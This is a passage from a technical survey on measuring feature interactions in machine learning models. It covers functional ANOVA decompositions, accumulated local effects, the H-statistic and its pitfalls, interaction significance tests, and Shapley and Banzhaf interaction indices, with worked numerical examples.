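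The second condition becomes harder to meet as features are added, although Il Idrissi and colleagues call their conditions reasonable. For three normal features with the same positive correlation ρ, the part of the matrix for the single features has smallest eigenvalue 1 − 2ρ, so the condition fails when ρ ≥ 0.5. Many real tables contain three columns this strongly correlated. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the decomposition may well still be unique in such cases, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

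### An explicit solution for categorical inputs

Existence proofs do not tell an analyst what to compute. For categorical inputs, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* writes the solution as a weighted sum of known functions. Each function belongs to a group S and to one choice of category z_i for every feature in it, leaving out each feature's last category:

φ_S,z(x) = Π (1[x_i = z_i] − 1[x_i = last]) / p_S(x_S), with the product over the features i in S.

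Each factor is +1 in the chosen category, −1 in the last one and 0 elsewhere. The denominator is the probability of the values that the group's features take. The paper calls dividing by this probability inverse likelihood weighting, and it produces hierarchical orthogonality. Averaging φ₁₂ times some function g(x₁) over the data weights each combination of values by its probability. That probability cancels the denominator, which leaves g(x₁) times a sum of +1 and −1 over the values of x₂, which is zero.

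The number of these basis functions equals the number of combinations of categories, so the weights c solve a square linear system, which the paper writes as Γc = μ. Each entry of Γ is the average product of two basis functions, and each entry of μ is the average product of the model's output and one basis function.

In the earlier house-price example, suppose 40% of houses are small and badly located, 40% are large and well located, and the two mixed kinds make up 10% each. Each size and each location then has probability 0.5, so the functions for size and location both take the values ±1/0.5 = ±2. The function for the pair is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the two common kinds and −1/0.1 = −10 for the two mixed kinds. The four prices give four equations for the four weights.

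| House | Price | Constant | Size | Location | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large, good location | 250 | 198 | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| large, bad location | 200 | 198 | 30 | −20 | −8 |
| small, good location | 180 | 198 | −30 | 20 | −8 |
| small, bad location | 150 | 198 | −30 | −20 | 2 |

Among large houses, 80% are well located, so their average interaction is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. The conditional formula would split the price of the large, well-located house into 198 + 42 + 38 − 28. The size effect of 42 is the 30 in the table plus 12 for the better locations that large houses tend to have. The interaction of −28 has the wrong sign for a model in which size and a good location reinforce each other.

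Solving the full system works up to about 10,000 combinations. Ten features with three categories each already have 59,049.

### Combinations that never occur

Most real datasets lack many combinations of feature values, so the decomposition is no longer unique. Suppose the data contain no large houses in good locations. A constant and two main effects fit the three remaining prices exactly (150, plus 50 for size, plus 30 for location), without an interaction term. The model still outputs 250 for a large house in a good location, 20 more than the additive formula, but no method that uses only the observed combinations can detect this difference. If size and location always varied together, there would be only two prices, and we could attribute the whole difference between them to either feature.

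*Exact Functional ANOVA* resolves the ambiguity by favouring low-order functions. Its algorithm goes through the basis functions from the lowest order upward and keeps a function only if those already kept cannot reproduce it on the observed rows. It stops when it has as many functions as there are distinct rows, or when it reaches a set limit. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, instead use penalised regression for yes/no inputs, and acknowledge that no rule yet identifies a single best decomposition in this setting. Both methods favour low-order explanations when more than one explanation fits the data, so finding few interactions in sparse data may partly reflect that preference.

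Low-order components are not always enough. Main effects alone, with 86 basis functions, reached an R² of about 1 on 8,124 rows for a boosted-tree model of whether a mushroom is poisonous. But they reached only 0.54 for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, 0.45 for a random forest on the board game Connect-4 and 0.36 for a network that predicts results of the video game Dota 2. For a transformer that classifies poker hands with 98% accuracy, they reached 0.003, because a pair or a straight depends on how cards relate to one another and a single card gives almost no information about the hand. On the digits, 10,000 basis functions raised the R² to 0.86 after 15 minutes of computation.

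### Continuous inputs

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extend the construction to continuous features between −1 and 1. In place of the +1 and −1 factors they use Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials whose members, apart from the constant, integrate to zero over that interval. A basis function for a group S multiplies one polynomial per feature and divides by the joint density of the group:

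ξ_S,m(x) ∝ Π φ_mⱼ(x_j) / p_S(x_S), with the product over the features j in S,

where φ_m is the polynomial of degree m. The proof of hierarchical orthogonality is the same as before. The density cancels the denominator, and the polynomial of any feature outside the smaller group integrates to zero. Ferrere and colleagues prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in this basis, and that small changes in the function cause only small changes in the coefficients. They need Stone's assumption that the density stays between two positive constants.

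The expansion is infinite, so in practice they cut it off. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Standardise each feature and squeeze it into the interval from −1 to 1 with the tanh function.
2. Estimate the density of every feature, and of every pair if the analysis includes pairs, and raise very low estimates to a floor, usually 0.01.
3. Evaluate the basis functions on the rows of the data, up to a chosen order and polynomial degree, and let a selection procedure discard the unhelpful ones.
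4. Fit the remaining coefficients to the model's outputs by least squares.

The procedure runs the model only on real rows, so it involves no extrapolation. Using polynomials up to degree 10 and terms of at most two features, there are 2,881 candidate functions for eight features and would be more than 324,000 for 81.

Ferrere and colleagues tried this on six tabular datasets and four kinds of model. Two are XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, and a neural network with three hidden layers. The other two are additive by design. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a sum of main effects and a few pairwise terms, and a neural additive model (NAM) has main effects only. The table gives the R² of the truncated decomposition, followed in brackets by the highest order it used.

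| Dataset | Rows | Features | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 17,379 | 8 | 0.92 (2) | 0.91 (2) | 0.96 (2) | – |
| California housing | 20,640 | 8 | 0.86 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.89 (2) | 0.94 (1) |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 0.91 (1) | 0.94 (1) | 0.90 (1) | – |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 0.89 (2) | 0.95 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.85 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 0.97 (2) | 1.00 (1) |
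| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 0.86 (1) | 0.89 (1) | 0.88 (1) | – |

The lowest value is 0.85, so one-feature and two-feature components reproduce most of these models' behavior on these data. The longest computation took 11 seconds. The estimated components were also close to hierarchically orthogonal, with no correlation above 0.10 between a sizeable interaction and its main effects.

The missing part can be estimation error even when a model has no higher-order interactions, as the two additive models show. The EBM for California housing contains nothing above order two, so a perfect method would reach 1.00. This one reached 0.89, so the whole 11% shortfall is estimation error. XGBoost's shortfall on the same data was 14%, so there is little reason to suspect strong interactions of order three or more.

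The R² could instead be too high, because it appears to be computed on the same rows that Ferrere and colleagues used for fitting. For the diabetes models, the procedure chose from 741 candidate functions with only 768 rows, so it may have partly fit noise.

Ferrere and colleagues present the estimator as a proof of concept. They leave open how fast the estimated components approach the true ones as the data grow, how to choose the order and degree at which to stop, and how errors in the estimated densities affect the components. In tests with known components, the estimates followed the true main effects closely, even for transformed normal inputs that violate the density assumption. They also argue against trying to recover 100% of the variance, because the last few percent are mostly noise. That may be right for a smooth summary, but an auditor should at least look at the rows where the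 decomposition and the model differ most, because the part left out still affects the model's output.

### Tree ensembles

Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm computes the same decomposition for boosted trees and random forests. It needs the trees as well as a data sample, so it does not work on a model that can only be queried. Access to the trees lets it use the fact that each tree's output is constant within each of a finite number of boxes.

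TreeHFD decomposes one tree at a time. The thresholds at which the tree splits each feature divide that feature's range into intervals, and together they divide the input space into a grid. Each component of the tree is a table of numbers, with one number per interval for a main effect and one per cell for a pair. TreeHFD finds these numbers by least squares, penalising both errors in reproducing the tree's outputs and violations of hierarchical orthogonality. If a grid cell contains no data, TreeHFD copies the value of the neighbouring cell with the most data. Adding up the tables of all the trees gives the components of the ensemble.

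A shallow tree uses few features, so the number of groups stays small even when the dataset has many columns. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with the depth of the trees, so Bénard prunes the trees first for deep random forests. By default, the decomposition stops at pairs of features.

Bénard proves that, as the sample grows, the estimates converge to a slightly coarser version of the decomposition, which treats the input density as constant within each cell. On nine public datasets, main effects and pairwise interactions explained all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance of XGBoost's outputs. For California housing, they left 1% unexplained, compared with 14% in Ferrere and colleagues' results for a differently trained model. This is further evidence that most of that 14% was estimation error.

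With TreeHFD, the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was 0.07. With TreeSHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, these correlations were often above 0.4 and reached 0.9. In the housing model, TreeSHAP assigned 16% of the variance to the interaction between longitude and latitude, while TreeHFD assigned it 4%. TreeHFD moved the rest into the main effects, and its longitude curve showed a clear price peak around San Francisco. In a model of bicycle rentals, TreeHFD still found a strong interaction between hour and day of the week, because rentals peak at commuting times on working days and in the middle of the day at weekends.

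*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) builds on TreeHFD for use beyond tabular data, in image models that base their predictions on named concepts.

### Accumulated local effects

Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed a simpler way to stay near the data, without estimating densities or solving a linear system. To plot the accumulated local effect of x₁, an analyst divides its range into intervals with equal numbers of rows. For each row, the analyst runs the model twice, with x₁ set to the lower and then the upper end of its interval and the other features unchanged. The analyst averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval, takes a running total of the averages from left to right, and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean is zero. No run changes x₁ by more than the width of one interval.

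For a pair of features, the intervals become the cells of a grid. The analyst runs the model at the four corners of each row's cell to get a four-cell contrast, averages the contrasts within each cell, accumulates the averages across the grid, and subtracts the remaining main effects. With 1,000 rows, a curve takes 2,000 model runs and a surface takes 4,000. The partial dependence curve and surface described earlier take 10 times and 100 times as many, respectively.

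For f = x₁ + x₂, every four-cell contrast is zero, so the method correctly gives no interaction at any correlation. For f = x₁x₂, the four approaches give four different decompositions. The table shows their components for standard normal features with ρ = 0.5. The constant is 0.5 in each case.

| Method | Main effect of x₁ | Interaction | Variance of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional formula | 0.5(x₁² − 1) | x₁x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.5 | 0.50 |
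| Marginal formula | −0.5 | x₁x₂ + 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Generalised functional ANOVA | 0.4(x₁² − 1) | x₁x₂ − 0.4(x₁² + x₂²) + 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.25(x₁² − 1) | x₁x₂ − 0.25(x₁² + x₂²) | 0.56 |

The generalised functional ANOVA assigns the least variance to the interaction, because its main effects form the best additive approximation to the model on these data. This makes it the right choice for measuring how much a model would lose without its interactions. Accumulated local effects lack this property. Their interaction is still correlated with x₁², so the variances of their components do not add up to the total. They are better suited to plotting the shape of an effect with little computation, for any kind of model.

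Strong correlation causes trouble for them too, because it leaves most grid cells away from the diagonal empty, and the surface there depends on how the software fills the gaps. Neither they nor the generalised functional ANOVA would detect the model that subtracts 5 when x₁ and x₂ are far apart, since almost no rows come near that region. An auditor who cares about rare or deliberately chosen inputs also needs a marginal or baseline analysis, though some of the interactions it finds will involve inputs that nobody has ever seen.

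## Measuring interaction strength across a dataset

A full decomposition usually has too many terms to read, so analysts often want a single number for each pair of features. The best known is the H-statistic from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It measures how far a pair's partial dependence surface (the model's average output with both features fixed) differs from the sum of the two single-feature curves.

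### The H-statistic

Let F_jk be the surface for features j and k, and F_j and F_k their separate curves, each shifted so that its mean over the data is zero. Then

H²_jk = Σ [F_jk(x_j, x_k) − F_j(x_j) − F_k(x_k)]² / Σ F_jk(x_j, x_k)²,

with both sums over the rows of the data. If the two features do not interact, the surface equals the sum of the curves and H² is zero.

Take f = x₁x₂ again, with independent yes/no features that each equal 1 half the time. The interaction and the two main effects each have a variance of 1/16, so the surface has a variance of 3/16 and H² = 1/3. Some software reports H instead, which is 0.58 here.

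Friedman and Popescu also define a one-against-all version, which measures whether a feature interacts with anything at all:

H²_j = Σ [f(x) − F_j(x_j) − F_−j(x_−j)]² / Σ f(x)²,

where F_−j is the partial dependence on all the features except j, and f is also shifted to mean zero. For three features, the numerator contains the part of the surface that the pairs and single features do not explain,

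F_jkl − F_jk − F_jl − F_kl + F_j + F_k + F_l,

squared and summed over the rows, and the denominator is the sum of F_jkl².

For independent features, these statistics are ratios of the variances in the functional ANOVA. H²_jk is the pair's own variance divided by the sum of that variance and the variances of the two main effects. H²_j is feature j's total Sobol index minus its lower Sobol index. In Sobol′'s eight-factor product, H² is 0.110/0.769 = 0.14 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.497 − 0.329 = 0.17 for x₁ with all the other features.

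The two denominators differ, which is easy to overlook. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports H for all six pairs of a network's four inputs. The largest value is 0.18, and the paper concludes that interactions account for less than 5% of the prediction's variance. But a pairwise H² is a share of the variance of that pair's joint partial dependence, not of the prediction's variance. The pairwise values also leave out interactions of order three or four, which the one-against-all version would have included.

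Friedman and Popescu recommend computing the one-against-all statistic first, then the pairs for the features that score high, and then the triples among the pairs that score high. This order saves computation, but it can miss an interaction. If f = x₁x₂x₃ and each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, H²_j is 1 for all three features, but every two-feature surface is flat, so the search finds no pairs and never tests the triple. A high one-against-all score without any high pairwise score is therefore a good reason to test triples.

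### Cost and stability

With n rows of data, one point on a partial dependence surface takes n model calls. Computing the surface at every row therefore takes n² calls, and each of the two single-feature curves takes another n², so a pair needs 3n². The one-against-all statistic needs only two partial dependence functions, or about 2n² calls. *Feature Interaction* reverses these totals, giving 2n² for a pair and 3n² for one-against-all. The single-feature curves can be reused, so once they are computed, each pair adds only n² calls. With 500 rows and 10 features, all 45 pairs take about 14 million calls.

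The R package hstats, described in *Interaction Statistics*, uses 500 rows by default for this reason, and its documentation warns that the estimates are "typically not very robust". Molnar's chapter recommends repeating the calculation on several subsamples to see how much the values vary. For tree ensembles, *Woodelf++* (2026) offers a faster algorithm for computing partial dependence and the interaction terms within it. If the model can only be queried, the superset measure is an alternative that takes less computation. Estimating it with 10,000 random draws takes 40,000 model calls.

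### High scores for negligible interactions

H² can be close to 1 for a pair of features that barely affects the output. Suppose the four kinds of house from the earlier example are equally common, so the main effects on price are ±30 for size and ±20 for location, and their interaction is ±5. The model also adds 0.1 if the house has a dark door and an odd number, or a light door and an even number, and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. All four features are independent, dark and light doors are equally common, and so are odd and even numbers.

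| Pair | Interaction | Variance of the surface | H² | Share of the model's total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size, location | ±5 | 1,325 | 0.019 | 1.9% |
| door colour, house number | ±0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0008% |

The interaction that is 50 times as large gets the lower score because size and location also have strong main effects. *REPID* (2022) shows algebraically that main effects cancel out of the numerator of H² but remain in the denominator.

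This also happens with trained models. A standard simulation by Jerome Friedman has ten features and the target 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ plus noise. Only x₁ and x₂ interact, and the last five features are irrelevant. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) found that, for a boosted-tree model of these data, the H-statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features, (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀), above the true interaction.

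One remedy is to drop the denominator. The square root of the average squared numerator is in the units of the prediction, and gives 5 and 0.1 for the two pairs in the table. The hstats documentation for *h2_pairwise* recommends this version for comparing pairs. The formula in Molnar's chapter takes the root of the sum instead of the average, so its values grow with the number of rows. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), the unnormalised statistic removed most of the strong false interactions among the noise features of Friedman's simulation. Friedman and Popescu suggest either computing H only for features that matter to the model or dividing by the variance of the whole model, as in the last column of the table.

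### Correlated features

The H-statistic is computed from partial dependence, so it has the same extrapolation problem. Sorokina and colleagues demonstrated this with the additive function x₁³ + x₂³ and features spread evenly between −10 and 10. For a rule-based model trained on these data, the interaction estimate was 0.024. When they removed every row in which both features were positive and retrained the model, the estimate rose to 0.082. The model now had no training data in that quarter, but the partial dependence surface still averaged over its outputs there.

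H² can also exceed 1. This happens, for example, when f = (x₁ − x₂)² and the two features are standard normal and strongly correlated. The partial dependence curves are x₁² and x₂² plus constants, and the interaction is −2x₁x₂. Each of these terms varies a lot, but they largely cancel because x₁ and x₂ are usually close, so the output varies much less than the interaction.

| Correlation | Variance of the model | Variance of the two curves added together | H² | Interaction's share in the generalised functional ANOVA |
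|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.268 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.5 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 7.24 | 90.5 | 99.7% |

Dropping the denominator does not help here. At a correlation of 0.9, the unnormalised statistic is 2.7, although the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.28. The generalised functional ANOVA from the previous section gives sensible shares, since neither feature alone is a good predictor of the gap between them.

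If the analyst can retrain the model, Friedman and Popescu propose discouraging false interactions during training. At each split in a tree, the training algorithm multiplies the score of any feature already used higher up the same branch by a factor above 1. The tree is then less likely to include a second feature that merely duplicates the first. They recommend the largest factor that does not reduce accuracy on held-out data.

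### Significance tests

If all the averages use the same rows, the numerator of H² is exactly zero for a model without the interaction, even on a small subsample. A nonzero numerator therefore establishes that the model contains the interaction, without a significance test. The interaction may still be absent from the process that generated the data, because a flexible model learns some interactions from noise.

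Friedman and Popescu answer it by measuring how large H becomes when there is nothing to find:

1. Fit an additive model to the data, for example with trees that have a single split.
2. Create an artificial dataset with the same feature values. Each row's target is its additive prediction plus the residual of a randomly chosen row.
3. Train the full model on this dataset with the original settings and compute H.
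4. Repeat this several times and compare the original H with the results.

They tested the procedure on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. With ten repetitions, it correctly identified the one three-way interaction and the one separate two-way interaction. For house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, they found that the number of rooms interacted with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio, but not in any three-way interaction. Ten repetitions are enough to estimate a mean and a standard deviation, but not a small p-value.

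The procedure requires retraining, so it cannot be used on a model that can only be queried. It can also fail. Sorokina and colleagues applied it to five noise-free datasets generated by x₁² + x₂², which has no interaction, with 50 artificial datasets for each. In three of the five, the original estimate was more than three standard deviations from the mean of the artificial datasets' estimates.

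Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, avoid retraining. To test whether feature j interacts with anything, they compare the model f with its interaction-free version g = F_j + F_−j. The test rests on the identity

Var f − Var g = Cov(f + g, f − g).

For each row of a test set, an analyst computes f + g and f − g, subtracts each quantity's mean and multiplies the two results. The average of these products, divided by its standard error, is approximately standard normal if there is no interaction. The test can also cover several features at once.

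In simulations with random forests and independent features, the false-positive rate stayed near the intended 5%, and 200 to 300 rows were enough to detect the interactions 80% of the time. With dependent features, the test needed 250 to 400 rows, and its false-positive rate rose slightly with sample size when the test covered two or three features. For a boosted-tree model of the Boston prices, the test flagged six features. Three of them (pollution, rooms and the pupil–teacher ratio) were among the five for which Friedman and Popescu had found strong evidence of interactions with a different model.

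The test has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that f and g have equal variances only if they are the same function, which is true for independent features but not in general. In the table above, at a correlation of 0.268, both variances are 4.29 although the model has a strong interaction, so the test would have almost no power. Second, the proof requires the training set to grow faster than the test set, so that any interaction learned from noise becomes too small to detect. If the model is fixed and the test set is very large, the test will flag even a trivial interaction that the model learned by accident.

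Welchowski and Edelmann also offer a version that tests whether interactions reduce prediction error, which is usually the better question for someone studying the world. In the Boston model, interactions among the six features reduced the mean squared error by 5.5% (p = 0.016).

Another safeguard is to fit a second model to independent data. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) selects a feature pair only if the interaction pattern found in the first model reappears in the second.

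### Retraining without the interaction

Sorokina and colleagues measure interactions without partial dependence. They train one model that may use any interaction and another that may not combine x_i and x_j, and compare their errors on test data. The strength of the interaction is the restricted model's error minus the unrestricted model's, with both divided by the standard deviation of the target. (The printed formula has the two errors in the opposite order.) They count an interaction as real if the difference exceeds three standard deviations of the unrestricted model's error over repeated training runs.

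It is hard to forbid an interaction without hurting the model in other ways. A single decision tree combines two features whenever both appear on the same branch. If the more important feature is at the root, forbidding the combination excludes the other feature from the whole tree, and accuracy falls even if the two do not interact. Sorokina and colleagues therefore use Additive Groves, in which each prediction is a sum of several trees and each tree is fitted to what the others leave unexplained. In the restricted model, no tree may contain both features, but different trees can use each of them. Whenever the algorithm needs a new tree, it grows one without x_i and one without x_j and keeps the more accurate one. To test a group of k features, it grows k candidates, each without a different member of the group.

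In a simulation with 1,000 training rows, the method detected six of the eight interacting pairs among the features that remained after selection, and wrongly flagged none of the 20 pairs that did not interact. The two pairs it missed had little effect on the target. On data from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, the researchers tested groups of increasing size and found a single interaction among six joints, which a pairwise analysis would have reported as 15 separate pairs. In records of house finch sightings, year interacted with latitude and longitude because an eye disease was spreading slowly across the north-eastern United States.

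When features are correlated, this approach tends to miss interactions, whereas the H-statistic tends to indicate interactions that don't exist. If x_k is nearly a copy of x_j, the restricted model can combine x_i with x_k instead without losing accuracy. Sorokina and colleagues therefore first remove every feature that the model can do without. Which of two near-copies they keep is arbitrary, so an interaction found with one may really belong to the other.

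The result describes the data and the Groves model, and another black box trained on the same data may have learned something different. An auditor could train the Groves on the black box's outputs instead of the original targets, which would show whether an additive formula can reproduce the black box on realistic inputs. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) instead starts from an additive model and measures how much each added pair reduces the error on new data. In its car-insurance example, the best first pair to add was the driver's claims-based bonus level and the vehicle brand, and the best second pair was the driver's age and the bonus level.

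### Regions where interactions vanish

A score gives the strength of an interaction but not what it does. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, divide the data into regions within which each feature has nearly the same effect on every row. Their method, GADGET, starts with one curve per row, showing how the prediction changes as x_j varies and the row's other features stay fixed. It shifts each curve to a mean of zero. If x_j interacts with nothing, the shifted curves are identical, so any spread among them comes from interactions. For a region A, the spread is

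R_j(A) = Σ Σ (h_i(x_j) − h̄(x_j))²,

summed over the rows i in A and a grid of values of x_j, where h_i is the shifted curve of row i and h̄ is the average curve. With independent features, the average of these squares over the whole dataset is the numerator of the one-against-all H²_j, also divided by the number of rows.

GADGET then grows a decision tree. At each step, it tries every candidate feature z and threshold t, and chooses the split that minimises

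Σ [R_j(left) + R_j(right)], summed over the features j of interest.

The tree stops splitting when it reaches a set depth or a minimum number of rows, or when another split would bring too little improvement. In one example, the target is 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ is positive and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise. The ordinary partial dependence curve for x₁ is almost flat, which suggests that x₁ has no effect. GADGET split a neural network's predictions at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the spread for x₁ and left one rising line and one falling line.

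The method also works with Shapley values or with the local differences behind accumulated local effects. The choice matters when features are strongly correlated. In a version of the same example with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₃, partial dependence put the first split on the wrong feature in 9 of 30 runs with a neural network, while accumulated local effects always led to the right one. With correlations up to 0.7, all the variants chose correctly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), which uses the same measure of spread, warns that a close correlate of an interacting feature also shows spread, so the feature chosen for a split may only be correlated with the one that interacts.

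To decide which features to include, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the target values, retrain the model and recompute the spread, typically 100 or 200 times. They keep a feature if its original spread exceeds 95% of its spreads from the shuffled data. They call this a detection procedure rather than a formal test because shuffling represents only one of many ways interactions could be absent. Shuffling also removes the main effects, which Friedman and Popescu's artificial datasets preserve. When the target was pure noise, the procedure flagged each feature in about 5% of 1,000 simulations, as intended. The rate can be higher if features depend strongly on each other and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true effect.

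In another simulation, x₁ interacted with x₂, x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂, and x₄ was irrelevant. The procedure almost always selected x₁ and x₂ and never the other two, while the H-statistic was above zero for all four features, with no obvious cut-off. However, this comparison used raw H values, and Friedman and Popescu's null procedure might also have excluded x₃ and x₄.

Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to a model that predicts whether a defendant's COMPAS score indicates a high risk of violent reoffending. Splitting the data by age and then by number of prior crimes removed 86% of the spread. The predicted differences by ethnicity and gender were largest among people over 32 with many prior crimes and among younger people with few. A single average effect of ethnicity would have hidden this pattern.

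Splitting the data into regions suits interactions in which one feature's effect changes abruptly when another feature crosses a threshold. In a smooth interaction such as x₁x₂, the effect of x₁ still varies within each region. If x₂ is uniformly distributed, splitting its range into two equal regions removes 75% of the variance in that effect, and splitting it into four removes 94%.

### The shape of an interaction

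SAILS, a method by Heiß and colleagues, describes smooth interactions directly. The analyst chooses one feature and computes the same differences as for accumulated local effects. Dividing each difference by the width of its interval gives a local slope for every row. Within each interval, SAILS then fits an additive model that predicts these slopes from the other features. For f = x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Within a narrow interval of x₁, 3x₁² is nearly constant, so the additive model recovers the interaction as a line in x₂.

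Comparing the fitted curves across intervals shows the type of interaction. If the curve for x₂ is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x₁. If the curve differs only in vertical scale, the interaction is a product of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. Otherwise, SAILS adds up the slopes across the intervals and plots the interaction as a family of curves.

Heiß and colleagues tested the method on known functions of nine features, three of them irrelevant, with 1,000 rows and 30 repetitions. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, the method detected the interacting features with very few false positives and classified every interaction type correctly. Detection remained accurate when features were correlated, even for an irrelevant feature whose correlation with the feature of interest was about 0.85. Classification was less robust, because any three-way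 interaction in the function made products much harder to recognise, including products of features outside the three-way term.

Heiß and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on a year of electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, and examined how the effect of solar radiation depends on six other features. The model predicted extra consumption when radiation and temperature were both low, plausibly because of lighting and heating, and when both were high, plausibly because of cooling. SAILS flagged all six features, with approximate p-values between 10⁻²⁵⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰. These values are a poor guide to importance. The slopes come from the model and contain no measurement noise, so even a weak interaction can look highly significant. The researchers treat the p-values as a heuristic.

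The additive models cannot represent interactions of order three or more, so the researchers recommend checking how well these models fit the slopes. In the Tetouan model, the average R² was 0.96. The remaining 4% could come from higher-order interactions or from the trees' step-like outputs, and R² alone does not separate the two.

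## Scoring interactions in a single prediction

A strong interaction across a dataset does not explain why the model priced one particular house at 290. To explain a single prediction, analysts most often use the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is what the group S wins. The Shapley value divides every Möbius coefficient equally among the features in its group:

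φ_i = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all groups S that contain feature i.

In the three-feature house example, size gets 50 + 20/2 + 15/2 + 15/3 = 72.5, location gets 45 and the garden gets 22.5. These add up to 140, the difference between the price of 290 and the baseline of 150.

An equivalent definition is based on revealing the features one at a time in random order and crediting each with the resulting change in v. A group's coefficient is added to v when its last feature is revealed. Each feature in the group is equally likely to be last, so they get equal shares on average.

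The Shapley value is the only rule with the following four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the output with all features known minus the output with none known.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two features with the same effect in every group get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.

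The equal division also hides interactions. A model that adds 72.5, 45 and 22.5 to 150 has the same Shapley values as the house model but no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature can take part in several interactions and still have a Shapley value of zero, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

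### Joint effects in different contexts

To score a group of features S, an analyst first has to decide which other features are already known. The discrete derivative measures the joint effect of S when only the features in some other group T are known:

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over L ⊆ S.

For a pair of features, the discrete derivative is the four-cell contrast. For size and location, it is 20 when the garden is removed and 290 − 225 − 190 + 160 = 35 when the garden is known. It equals the Möbius coefficient, or pure effect, when T is empty, and the full effect when T contains all other features. An interaction index uses a value function to give each group one score, usually a weighted average of the group's discrete derivatives over all possible T.

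Roubens and Grabisch (1999) gave two such averages an axiomatic basis in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. With d features in total, the **Shapley interaction index** is

I(S) = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − |S|)! / (d − |S| + 1)!] Δ_S(T), summed over all T outside S.

For a pair, this gives each size of T the same total weight. Besides linearity, dummy and symmetry, it is defined by a recursive property, which says that a pair's score is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always known, minus its Shapley value when the other is always removed. In the house example, size is worth 85 on average when the location is known and 57.5 when it is not, so the pair scores 27.5.

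The **Banzhaf interaction index** gives every T the same weight:

B(S) = Σ Δ_S(T) / 2^(d − |S|), summed over all T outside S.

This amounts to tossing a coin for each remaining feature to decide whether it is known. The index has a similar recursive property, but its single-feature scores are Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. If an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. Shapley values lack this property, which could matter for text if the software splits a word into several pieces.

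With three features, the two indices agree on the score of each pair. In the house example, the scores are 27.5 for size and location, 22.5 for size and garden, and 7.5 for location and garden. The last pair has a Möbius coefficient of zero, so its score comes entirely from the triple. These scores cannot be added to the Shapley values to explain the price, because the Shapley values already account for the whole difference of 140.

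### Scores that add up to the prediction

To explain the output with main effects and a limited number of interactions, an analyst chooses a maximum order and requires the scores of all feature groups up to that order to add up to the output minus the baseline, a property called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only score for single features that satisfies efficiency, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Once pairs are included, many indices satisfy all four properties, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

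Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) propose the **Shapley–Taylor index** in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. For a maximum order k, groups smaller than k keep their Möbius coefficients, and groups of size k get

(k/d) Σ Δ_S(T) / C(d − 1, |T|), summed over all T outside S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The additional property that defines it is called interaction distribution. If a model's output depends only on whether all the features in one group are present, no smaller group inside it gets any credit, unless that smaller group has the maximum size k. If features arrive in random order, the coefficient of a larger group goes to the last k of its members to arrive.

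Bordt and von Luxburg instead start from the Shapley interaction index and correct the lower-order scores. Their **n-Shapley values**, which some software calls k-SII, use the Shapley interaction index for groups of size n. Smaller groups get

Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B_(n−|S|) Σ I(S ∪ K), summed over K outside S with |S| + |K| = n.

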